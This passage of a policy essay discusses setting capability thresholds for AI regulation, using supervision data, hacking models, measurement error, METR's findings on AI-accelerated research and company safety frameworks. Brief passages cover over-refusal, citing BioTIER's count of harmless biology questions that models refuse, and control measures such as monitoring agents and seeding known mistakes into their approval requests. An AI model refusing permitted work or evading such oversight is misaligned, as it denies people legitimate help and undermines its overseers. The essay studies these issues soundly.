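One reply is that an agent's level of autonomy is a poor guide to risk unless the setting is also known. An agent free to run any code on an isolated computer can do less damage than one that needs a careless treasurer's approval for each bank transfer. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025) also argues that human approval is only one of many controls. Engineers can limit an agent's access to what the task needs, monitor it, audit its work and build in automatic cut-offs, and these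 measures don't weaken when the user stops paying attention.

The other reply is more damaging, because it concerns the partial autonomy that Mitchell and colleagues would allow. Their argument assumes that a supervisor reduces risk at every level, but supervision itself may get worse as the system gets better. Suppose three generations of an agent each take 1,000 actions (the numbers are invented):

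| | Harmful mistakes by the agent | Share the supervisor catches | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent | 100 | 95% | 5 |
| Fairly reliable agent | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Very reliable agent | 4 | none | 4 |

The second agent makes a fifth as many mistakes as the first but does twice the damage, because its supervisor has learned to trust it. As capability increases, harm rises and then falls, so net benefit could fall and then recover. If net benefit fell again at very high capability, the curve would no longer have the single peak of the earlier example.

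### What driving shows about partial automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave a person to watch for rare failures. People are bad at this, and they lose the skill they would need to step in.

Cars provide the most data. On the standard scale, a level 2 car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road throughout. In a level 3 car, the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 car needs no driver within certain areas or conditions.

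There is good evidence that drivers supervise badly. In an investigation of Tesla's level 2 system, Autopilot, that closed in 2024, the American road safety regulator found 211 crashes in which the car's front hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. These crashes killed 14 people. In 59 of the crashes the regulator examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, long enough for an attentive driver to brake. Drivers can also be slow to take over on request. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 drivers who faced no emergency took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control.

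Other evidence suggests that the problem is smaller in ordinary use. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 21 Tesla owners over about 112,000 miles of driving with Autopilot and concluded in 2019 that the drivers generally stayed alert enough to take over in difficult situations. But people who volunteer to have cameras in their cars may be more careful than most. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, examined crash records for Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but no clear increase in crashes either.

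At the other end of the scale, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles the company's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Waymo has an interest in the result, and its cars have more sensors than ordinary cars and operate in areas it has mapped in detail.

So driving supports only part of the claim that partial automation is the most dangerous kind. Drivers do get worse at supervising partly automated cars, and good full automation looks much safer than either partial automation or manual driving. But nobody has shown that partly automated cars crash more than manual ones. The harm from inattention may roughly cancel the help from the software, which would make the two about equally safe.

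### When investment favours attackers first

A second reason why a curve might turn twice is that the balance between attack and defence can shift as both sides invest more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) model land invasion and hacking in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* and find that growth in investment helps attackers as long as both sides invest little, and helps defenders once both invest a lot. A small army can't guard a long border, so a few extra troops on each side mostly let the invader exploit more gaps. Once the defender can cover the whole border, further troops on both sides mostly strengthen the defence.

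For hacking, a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a program has ten security flaws. Attackers and defenders each find some of them independently, and defenders fix whatever they find. Attackers can break in if they find at least one flaw the defenders missed.

| Chance that attackers find each flaw | Chance that defenders find each flaw | Chance that attackers can break in |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9% |
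| 10% | 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |

Attackers rarely find flaws in software when both they and the defenders are weak at searching for them. If both are strong, defenders have already fixed nearly all the flaws. AI that searches for flaws could make both sides stronger.

The result depends on assumptions that can fail. The number of flaws has to be limited, but real software gains new ones with each update. Defenders also have to install the repairs, and a hospital with old equipment may take months. If attackers find 90% of the flaws but defenders fix only 50%, a break-in is almost certain. The model shows that danger can stop rising as capability grows, but it doesn't guarantee that more capability will eventually make everyone safer.

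### What a limit in the middle would do

If the curve falls and then recovers, a regulator who reacts to the first signs of harm can make things worse. In the hacking example, a limit set at the point where both sides find half of the flaws would hold society at 94%, and either a lower or a higher limit would be better. Yet the case for a limit looks strongest at that point, because break-ins have become so common.

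Society also loses some benefits while it moves from simple tools to reliable agents. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it gains 100 units a year from simple tools, 60 from poorly supervised agents and 150 from reliable ones. If the period of poorly supervised agents lasts three years, society loses 120 units compared with keeping simple tools, and needs 2.4 years with reliable agents to make up for them. If it lasts ten years, the loss is 400 units and recovery takes eight years. If nobody ever builds reliable agents, society never makes up the loss.

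The net benefit of high autonomy is also less certain for general AI than for cars. A car that drives itself perfectly still only has to drive, but an agent that no longer needs supervision on today's tasks may soon get harder ones, with more access and larger consequences, and its net benefit could fall again. The recovery in the middle of the curve is therefore not a reason to remove limits altogether.

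A regulator can also shorten or fill in the dip by letting defenders use a capability first. If defenders find 90% of the flaws in the example while attackers still find 50%, the chance of a break-in falls from 94% to 40%. Another way is to test supervision directly. An employer could slip known mistakes into an agent's requests for approval and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch few, the agent should either do less or have safeguards that don't depend on the reviewers. Both methods change who uses the capability and how, without requiring the regulator to find the exact bottom of the curve.

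### A line based on the speed of AI progress

Many researchers worry most about AI that can do AI research autonomously, because it could speed up its own development. That would leave less time to update tests and defences for each new model. The danger therefore depends on how fast capabilities grow as well as how advanced they are.

Asking staff how much AI speeds them up is an unreliable way to measure this. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

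In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed measuring the pace of AI progress. They looked for a line that would fit the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, rather than estimating expected harm as they had for cybercrime, because automated AI research has no precedent to calculate from. A model crosses their threshold when it makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months.

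To check whether a company's AI progress is accelerating, a regulator takes the score of the company's newest leading model on Epoch AI's capabilities index, subtracts the score of a leading model at least three months older, and divides the difference by the time between them. The regulator then compares this rate with the company's rate in a fixed earlier period. The period has to be fixed because a baseline that rose with recent progress could hide even a very large acceleration.

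On Anthropic's own version of the index, scores rose from 145 for Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The baseline, from two models from 2024 and early 2025, was 16.4 points a year. Progress was 2.66 times as fast as the baseline, well short of five times.

Measurement error alone is unlikely to put a company over the line. At the old rate, a company gains about 4 points in three months, and crossing the line would take five times that, or about 20. If each score could be off by 3 points, the difference between two scores would typically be off by about 4. That error could make an ordinary quarter look like no progress or twice the trend, but probably not five times the trend.

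By the same arithmetic, a company could progress at four times the old rate for a whole year without crossing the threshold. Anterola and colleagues describe the threshold as a floor that every company should be willing to accept. It also measures past progress, since a new model's score reflects research done before that model could help.

### Did progress speed up in 2026?

METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to assess how much AI was accelerating its R&D. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the published estimate that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with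 a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

All of these figures are below five, so the proposed threshold has not been crossed, but some are above two, Anthropic's own early warning line. The company said publicly in August that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company called it plausible that it had passed that mark, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considers it plausible that the July models had crossed the line, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating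 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already.

How much of the acceleration AI caused also matters. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If so, AI alone raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and a rule that counted only AI's contribution would put Anthropic below two. dprkay found that the chart also fits a different pattern quite well, with a single jump when the larger Mythos models arrived and then growth at 1.63 times the old rate. Such a jump raises the measured rate for a while even if progress then returns to normal.

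In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. But in late November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported.

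The two companies' reports can both be right about speed, because they cover different companies and different indexes. They conflict mainly about cause, as do Google DeepMind's own two statements. Anterola and colleagues would apply their threshold even when the cause is uncertain, because they argue that faster progress increases the other risks from AI whatever drives it. That is a strong argument for a rule on speed, since a regulator who had to prove the cause first could not yet act.

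The choice of index matters more for research than for most uses. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's general index. On the software engineering part, which is closer to AI research, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A regulator could therefore see a break in one index but not in the other.

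Outsiders also see only the models that companies release. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. A company could even delay a release to avoid officially crossing the line. Anterola and colleagues suggest outside audits for such cases. To apply the rule on time, the auditors would need the scores of internal models and the dates staff began using them.

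## Where should the line go when the measurements are wrong?

A regulator who could measure capability exactly would put the line at the peak of the benefit-harm curve. In the invented example from the beginning, where a capability at level *c* brings a benefit of 56*c* − *c*² and a harm of *c*³, the peak is at level 4, with a net benefit of 144 units. Real test results can be well above or below the true level. A regulator can allow for this by setting the line lower, but how much lower depends on both the size of the error and the shape of the curve.

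### How much margin random error justifies

Suppose developers always build up to the line, and a model's true capability is equally likely to be 2 levels above or 2 levels below its measured capability. With the line at 4, half of the models are really at level 6, where net benefit is 84, and half are at level 2, where it is 100. The average net benefit is 92, which is 52 units lower than it would be with accurate measurements.

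Overshooting the peak by 2 levels reduces net benefit by 60 units, while undershooting by the same amount reduces it by 44, so the regulator should set the line slightly below the peak. For a line at *L*, the average net benefit is 44*L* − *L*² − *L*³ − 4, which is greatest when *L* is about 3.5.

| Error in the measured level | Line | Average net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 144 |
| 1 up or down | 4 | 131 |
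| 1 up or down | 3.9 (best) | 131 |
| 2 up or down | 4 | 92 |
| 2 up or down | 3.5 (best) | 95 |
| 2 up or down | 3 | 92 |
| 2 up or down | 2 | 72 |

The best margin recovers only about 3 of the 52 lost units. Halving the error recovers about 36 more, and the exact position of the line then hardly matters. On a smooth curve like this one, a regulator should spend money on better tests before arguing about margins. If the curve fell equally steeply on both sides of the peak, random error would still cause losses, but the best position for the line would not change.

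### When harm has a cliff

The result changes if a true capability of 6 or higher causes a disaster that subtracts 1,000 units. With the line at 4, half of the models reach level 6, and the average falls from 92 to −408. With the line at 3.5, the highest true level is 5.5, so no disaster happens and the average is still about 95. Lowering the line by half a level now raises the average by about 500 units, compared with 3 units without the disaster.

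This approach works only because the error never exceeds 2, and real errors have no fixed limit. If errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a line at 4 gives an average of 108 units, after a loss of 23 to occasional disasters. The best line is at about 3.4 and gives an average of 124, although a disaster still happens about one time in 200. The best margin now depends on how often very large errors occur, and regulators can't learn that from a handful of tests.

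A safety margin is therefore most valuable where a regulator has reason to expect that a small gain in capability will sharply increase the danger. The experiments on persuasion have not shown such a jump. There could easily be one in biology, because an attack plan may be useless until it has no critical mistakes left.

### Known bias moves the line by its full size

If a test always gives a result one level too low, a model that measures 3 is really at the peak, level 4, so the line has to move from 4 to 3. A random error twice as large as this constant bias shifted the best line by only half a level.

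Without a cliff or any random error, a regulator who overlooked this bias would lose 14 units. With the cliff at 6 and a random error of 2, the loss would be far larger. Half of the models at the apparently safe line of 3.5 would really be at 6.5, and the average result would be −417.

For AI, evaluators often know the direction of a bias but not its size. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and that current tests can't rule out a harmful capability. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that flawed tests can also overstate practical performance, and that uncertainty doesn't prove there is a hidden danger. A regulator who thinks a test reads between 0 and 2 levels too low should lower the line by about 1 level and treat the remaining uncertainty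 as random error. Repeating the same test won't reduce this uncertainty, as it would with ordinary random error.

### One success as a trigger

A regulator also has to decide which test results count as crossing the line. For hacking, Anterola and colleagues would require extra safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks on The Last Ones, a simulated network, is distinguishable from zero, meaning that the exact lower confidence bound is above zero. The number of runs, the software and a budget of 100 million tokens would be fixed in advance.

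The rule uses a confidence bound so that a single lucky run would not decide the outcome, but it does not achieve this. The lower bound is exactly zero if every run fails and above zero if even one succeeds, however many runs there were. The rule therefore amounts to "one success is enough", and its strictness depends on the number of runs.

| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in 10 runs | In 59 runs |
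|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 40% | 95% |
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% |

With ten runs, a model that succeeds 5% of the time would avoid the extra safeguards more often than not. The rule also needs to prevent developers from repeating the test until a model passes. A model with a 20% success rate has an 11% chance of failing all ten runs, but a developer who could repeat the series five times and report only the most favorable one would have a 43% chance of reporting a series with no successes.

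There is still a good case for drawing the line at the first success. Anterola and colleagues say that no model from before 2026 completed the attack, so the first success marks a real change, and a regulator can defend that boundary more easily than a figure such as 5%. One genuine success also proves that a model has the capability, however many other attempts fail.

### What a clean test result proves

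When a model fails every run, the highest success rate compatible with the result follows from a short formula. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For 10 failures it is 26%. (The 31% given earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the two ends.)

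Evaluators need 59 failures without a success to bring the upper bound on a model's success rate below 5% at 95% confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests the reliability of trained control software, gives about 45 for the same limit at 90% confidence. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the formula to software that reads invoices and bank statements, and finds that it takes about 2,995 trials without an error to bring the upper bound on the error rate below one in a thousand.

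These numbers assume independent trials. Invoices from one supplier share a template, so a hundred of them contain much less information than a hundred from different suppliers. The same goes for repeated attacks on one simulated network.

Developers also count trials in different ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares reported results at or near zero. An OpenAI result came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 tries at each. Google counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 tries succeeded. A bare "0%" may be a rounded figure. A regulator who wants to compare such results has to specify what counts as a trial.

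Dangerous projects usually have several steps, and evaluators often test each step separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a record with no successes implies about an attacker who keeps trying. In its example, a model fails all ten tries at each of four steps, and the regulator wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the project is at most 1%. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, the record meets that standard for up to 169 tries by the attacker under one formula, and slightly more with a computer-assisted bound. If the attacker keeps the progress already made, the record meets it for only 10 tries.

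Suppose an attack has four steps, and each try at a step has a one in ten chance of success. An attacker who has to start again after every failure has less than a 1% chance of finishing within 100 tries, while one who keeps all progress has a 99% chance. Keeping progress is often the more realistic assumption, since a hacker who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails. The calculation also assumes that the model never does better in real use than it did in the tests, which the tests can't confirm.

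Rare harms are the hardest to rule out. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a run of harmless answers should lower the odds that a model has a given harm rate rather than one half as high. When the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 harmless answers in a row cut the odds of the higher rate to a tenth of their starting value. When the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 harmless answers cut those odds by less than a quarter.

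Using a test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones helps more than running a longer test. If a method of attack succeeds 90% of the time on dangerous models and 10% of the time on safe ones, a single failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers at the lower pair of rates. But evaluators would need to know how often the method succeeds on safe models, because an attack that works equally well on both kinds doesn't help distinguish them, however high its success rate.

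### Guard bands and the burden of proof

Engineers have a standard way to deal with measurements near a limit. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), distinguishes the limit on the true value from the limit on the measured value. The gap between them is called a guard band. Without one, the true value of an item that measures exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being on the wrong side.

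A guard band can protect either party. In the guide's example, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only at a reading of 107 km/h or more. If drivers instead had to prove with the same confidence that they were within the limit, they would need a reading of about 94 km/h or less. Shifting the burden of proof therefore moves the threshold by 13 km/h.

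Suppose a regulator wants to restrict any model that completes attacks more than 5% of the time. The table shows how three rules would apply to the results on The Last Ones and to one hypothetical result. The lower and upper bounds each have 95% confidence.

| Result | Lower and upper bound | Restrict only if danger is proven | Restrict after one success | Restrict unless safety is proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
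| 0 of 10 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0% and 26% | no | no | yes |
| 0 of 59 (hypothetical) | 0% and 5% | no | no | no |
| 2 of 10 (GPT-5.5) | 4% and 51% | no | yes | yes |
| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview) | 30% and 85% | yes | yes | yes |

If the regulator has to prove danger, even a model that succeeds twice in ten runs stays unrestricted. The developer then gains from running few tests, just as the chemical manufacturer gains from a small study. Under the one-success rule, the regulator still has to prove danger, but a single success is enough proof. The developer still gains from running fewer tests, because each extra run is another chance for the model to be restricted.

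If the developer has to prove safety, it has an incentive to test more instead of less, because ten runs without a success are not enough and 59 are. But harmless models will often fail. A model with a true success rate of 1%, far below the limit, has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 59 runs. As before, more testing helps more than changing the margin. If the developer does 124 runs and the regulator tolerates up to two successes, the confidence is still 95%, but the chance of wrongly restricting this model falls to 13%.

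The guide shows the same drawback in a factory that makes precision resistors. Ninety of every 100 resistors meet the specification. Inspection with a guard band lets only one bad resistor through, but it also rejects seven good ones, which make up 44% of all rejects. In another calculation, a measuring system five times as precise cuts the share of good items wrongly rejected from about 1.5% to 0.07% and lets fewer bad ones through.

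AI meets few of the conditions for this method. The guide assumes that engineers have already corrected every known bias and are measuring one quantity with essentially one true value. But a model has many skills, and its success rate depends on its budget and software. The guide also notes that wrong decisions are rare when a factory seldom makes items near the limit. But if AI developers build up to the line, most of their best models will be near it.

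### Combining a test with other evidence

A confidence bound uses only the results of one test, but a regulator usually knows more than that. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose using Bayesian networks to include this other evidence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link, so new evidence about one part changes the estimates for the others. Their example is phishing, where AI can make messages more realistic, more targeted and more numerous, while defenders use AI to stop them. They want thresholds expressed in numbers, with the uncertainty stated, but do not propose a particular one.

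An example with a single link shows how this differs from a confidence bound. Suppose a regulator initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a model completes an attack in 20% of runs, and a 70% chance that it does so in only 1%. After ten failures in ten runs, the probability that the model is the dangerous kind falls to about 5%. If releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 1,000 units and restricting a harmless one causes a loss of 40, restriction is better when that probability is above about 4%, so the regulator should still restrict the model.

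A regulator who started at 10% instead of 30% would end up at about 1% and should release it. The two regulators would reach opposite decisions from the same test result, and for a new capability there may be little evidence about which starting point is right. The method still helps because both have to state their starting points, which others can then challenge.

### Can AI regulators divide by ten?

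Dividing a dose by an uncertainty factor makes sense because zero milligrams means no exposure and 5 milligrams is a tenth of 50. Test scores don't work this way, since a model that scores zero may still have some of the capability, and one that scores 5 doesn't necessarily have a tenth of the capability of one that scores 50.

Suppose models become dangerous when they answer 80% of questions correctly on a test with four options per question. A limit set at a tenth of that score would be 8%, which would forbid even a model that guesses at random, since it would get 25%. If the regulator instead divided the odds of a correct answer (4 to 1) by ten, the limit would be 29%, barely above guessing. Both calculations divide by ten, and nothing about the test makes one of them right.

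The reasons for using uncertainty factors also apply to AI. Toxicologists have to extrapolate from rats to people and from the average person to the most sensitive. Similarly, AI regulators have to extrapolate from a simulated network to a real one and from the average user to the most skilled attacker. But they lack a unit in which to apply the factor and a record of past cases from which to estimate its size, though they could look for a unit elsewhere.

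The length of programming task that leading models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months, so a tenfold margin in task length corresponds to about a year of progress. A regulator could instead state the margin as a year, and require safeguards once forecasts put the dangerous level less than 12 months away. This suits the purpose of a margin, which is to give developers and defenders time to prepare. But if progress became twice as fast, a level forecast to be a year away would arrive in six months, so the regulator would have to keep updating the forecast.

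Training compute has a true zero, so lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations is a real tenfold cut. If better data and algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every 9 to 13 months, those improvements will offset the cut in about two and a half to three and a half years.

**Expected harm.** A tenfold margin is easy to apply to expected harm, because dollars and lives can be divided by ten. For a system like Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues calculated a target for attackers' access of 1.5% of the public level. A tenfold margin would lower that target to 0.15%. Because the margin applies to access and not to capability, vetted users could keep the full benefit.

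Errors in the inputs could use up that margin. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to calculate a limit at all. They also warn against assuming only one way to complete each step of an attack. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a step, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance of completing it is 19%. A model that included only one would understate the harm by almost half.

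Expected harm is the best of these units in principle, because it is closest to what people care about. A time margin is more practical for now, at least for autonomy, where the trend is fairly well established.

### Raising the line as evidence comes in

A regulator can also start with a low line and raise it over time. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a society that can switch each sector of its economy to a new, faster-growing technology. The technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely, so society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

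In their numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, half of the sectors that have switched to the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. The best path reaches full adoption after about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and after almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points.

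A better technology should therefore spread more slowly, because the damage grows with the technology's power. Most of the benefit from fast growth also lies in the distant future, so a short delay loses little of it. This result holds only when the damage is large. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The wait before full adoption depends heavily on how soon a disaster would become apparent. If the average delay is 2 years instead of 20, the wait falls to between 11 and 13 years under the model's formula. For AI, this is a reason for monitoring and incident reports that reveal harm early, since they would let a regulator raise the line sooner.

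The model assumes that society learns at the same rate whether many sectors use the technology or none do, which is doubtful for AI. If people discover the harms of AI mainly by using it, they learn little by waiting, and a regulator should allow early use where mistakes are small and reversible. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and leave it to future work. They also note that faster adoption can be best if regulation prevents misuse.

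Companies in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is a regulatory sandbox, in which sectors with little potential for harm may use the technology freely while the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date. An AI regulator could set similar conditions on release, starting with vetted users and widening access if no serious harm appears. Publishing a model's weights should come last, because nobody can recall the copies.

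### The case against wide margins

In the first example, without a cliff, a margin of one level gives an average of 92 units, the same as no margin. A margin of two levels gives 72, which is worse than ignoring the measurement error. Half of the models at that line are at the peak and the other half are useless.

The loss is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the people who suffer it. A patient whose drug arrives five years late will probably never know that a limit on AI delayed it, whereas everyone would know about an attack. BioTIER measures a small part of this loss by counting the harmless biology questions that models refuse, but regulators have no comparable figure for research that nobody started. A margin also adds no safety if attackers can download an equally capable model elsewhere.

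But a small chance of a cliff can justify a large margin. Suppose the regulator suspects that the 1,000-unit disaster begins at level 4 instead of 6. Only a line just below 2 would then be safe, and it would give up about 23 units compared with the best line on the smooth curve. That line is worth choosing if the regulator thinks the chance of such a cliff is above roughly 5%.

Someone can imagine a sudden rise in harm at any level of capability, and the same arithmetic would then justify stopping almost anywhere. A regulator who wants a wide margin should therefore have to explain what would cause the rise and why it would begin near that level. For an attack plan in biology, evaluators can at least count the critical mistakes that remain. A regulator who cannot explain this would do better to keep the margin narrow and pay for more accurate tests.

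## Where do laws and company frameworks draw the line now?

The European Union and American states draw legal lines mainly to determine which AI developers must test their models, publish safety plans and report accidents. None of them forbids a company to release a model simply because it is too capable. The developers themselves decide which capabilities count as dangerous.

### What the laws require

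| Instrument | Where the line is | What follows beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations of training compute | The developer must assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk tiers that each developer defines, with a safety margin | The developer goes ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents |
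| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| US minimum standards, due by January 31, 2027 | Not yet known | Six companies have agreed to take part |

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", though the developer can try to rebut this. The European Commission can also add models below that line, which matters because compute is a weak proxy for capability. If a model raises serious concerns, the Commission can ask the company to restrict or withdraw it. Apart from the Act's ban on harmful manipulation, this power is the closest any of these laws comes to a limit, but officials would apply it case by case rather than at a preset capability level.

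Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code of Practice, which covers four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. A signatory defines measurable risk tiers, normally in terms of capability, including at least one that its model has not yet reached. It also adds a safety margin to allow for tests that understate the model's abilities, later improvements to the model and safeguards that may fail. Of the five instruments, only the Code explicitly requires a margin for measurement error. However, the company sets both the tiers and the size of the margin, so the Code limits capability only at the levels the company chooses.

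SB 53 and the RAISE Act address catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI sets a far higher threshold for severe harm, so a company can be legally required to plan for disasters that its own framework would not count as severe.

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise little in their frameworks. The law's compute threshold may also be too high, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it.

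The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releases that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban and aligned the law with California's. The law now imposes only duties to publish and report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The federal standards are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. The standards due in January concern companies' internal controls, which suggests they will set procedures rather than cap capability.

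### How three companies define a dangerous level

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) dates from April and was the latest version on Google DeepMind's website in July. OpenAI sets out its own approach in its *Preparedness Framework*, which it rewrote in April 2025, and uses a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets Californian and European law.

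| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower line | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make a known type of weapon | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known threat | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to risk "significant but not severe harm" |
| Biology, higher line | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed for a new weapon | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the work itself | Helps the same attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
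| Manipulation | No line | No tiers yet | Can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" where stakes are high (exploratory) |
| AI research | Can replace all research staff at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | Achieves a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Progress is "substantially accelerating", or AI can replace any research team |

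The companies draw their biology lines in different places. Google's higher line covers roughly the same attackers as the other companies' lower line, and Google has no separate line for well-resourced teams of experts. Anthropic describes such a team as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model crosses Anthropic's higher line if it lets that team do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, and the resulting weapon could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

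All three companies define at least some of their lines relative to a fixed point in the past. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's higher biology line uses the best AI models of 2023. If companies instead compared each new model with the one before, ten models that each raised attackers' chances by 10% would together raise those chances 2.6-fold, and no single comparison would look alarming.

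But companies do consider rival models when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Google may judge that a release adds little risk if similarly capable models with weak safeguards are already public. Anthropic can make a similar argument, but its board and an oversight trust must approve the risk report if the argument plays a major role. The argument is reasonable for a single release, but if every company uses it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

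The thresholds for AI research are even further apart. A company whose progress tripled because of AI would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's, and Google gives no number. In July 2026 Anthropic also specified that its threshold is not crossed if AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, if the rate of progress would have halved without AI and AI restores it, AI has doubled the pace, but Anthropic sees no reason to expect further acceleration. This makes the rule easier to apply, since nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

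### What the companies added and dropped

According to Longterm Wiki, OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, treated persuasion as one of four main risks, alongside weapons, hacking and autonomy. The 2025 version dropped it, and OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

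The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has to cover the risks in the EU Code, includes manipulation again. In it, OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand. The experiment with the chatbot that secretly argued about basic income partly supports this. But a company that relies on monitoring alone may not notice a sudden jump in persuasive power until people are already using the model.

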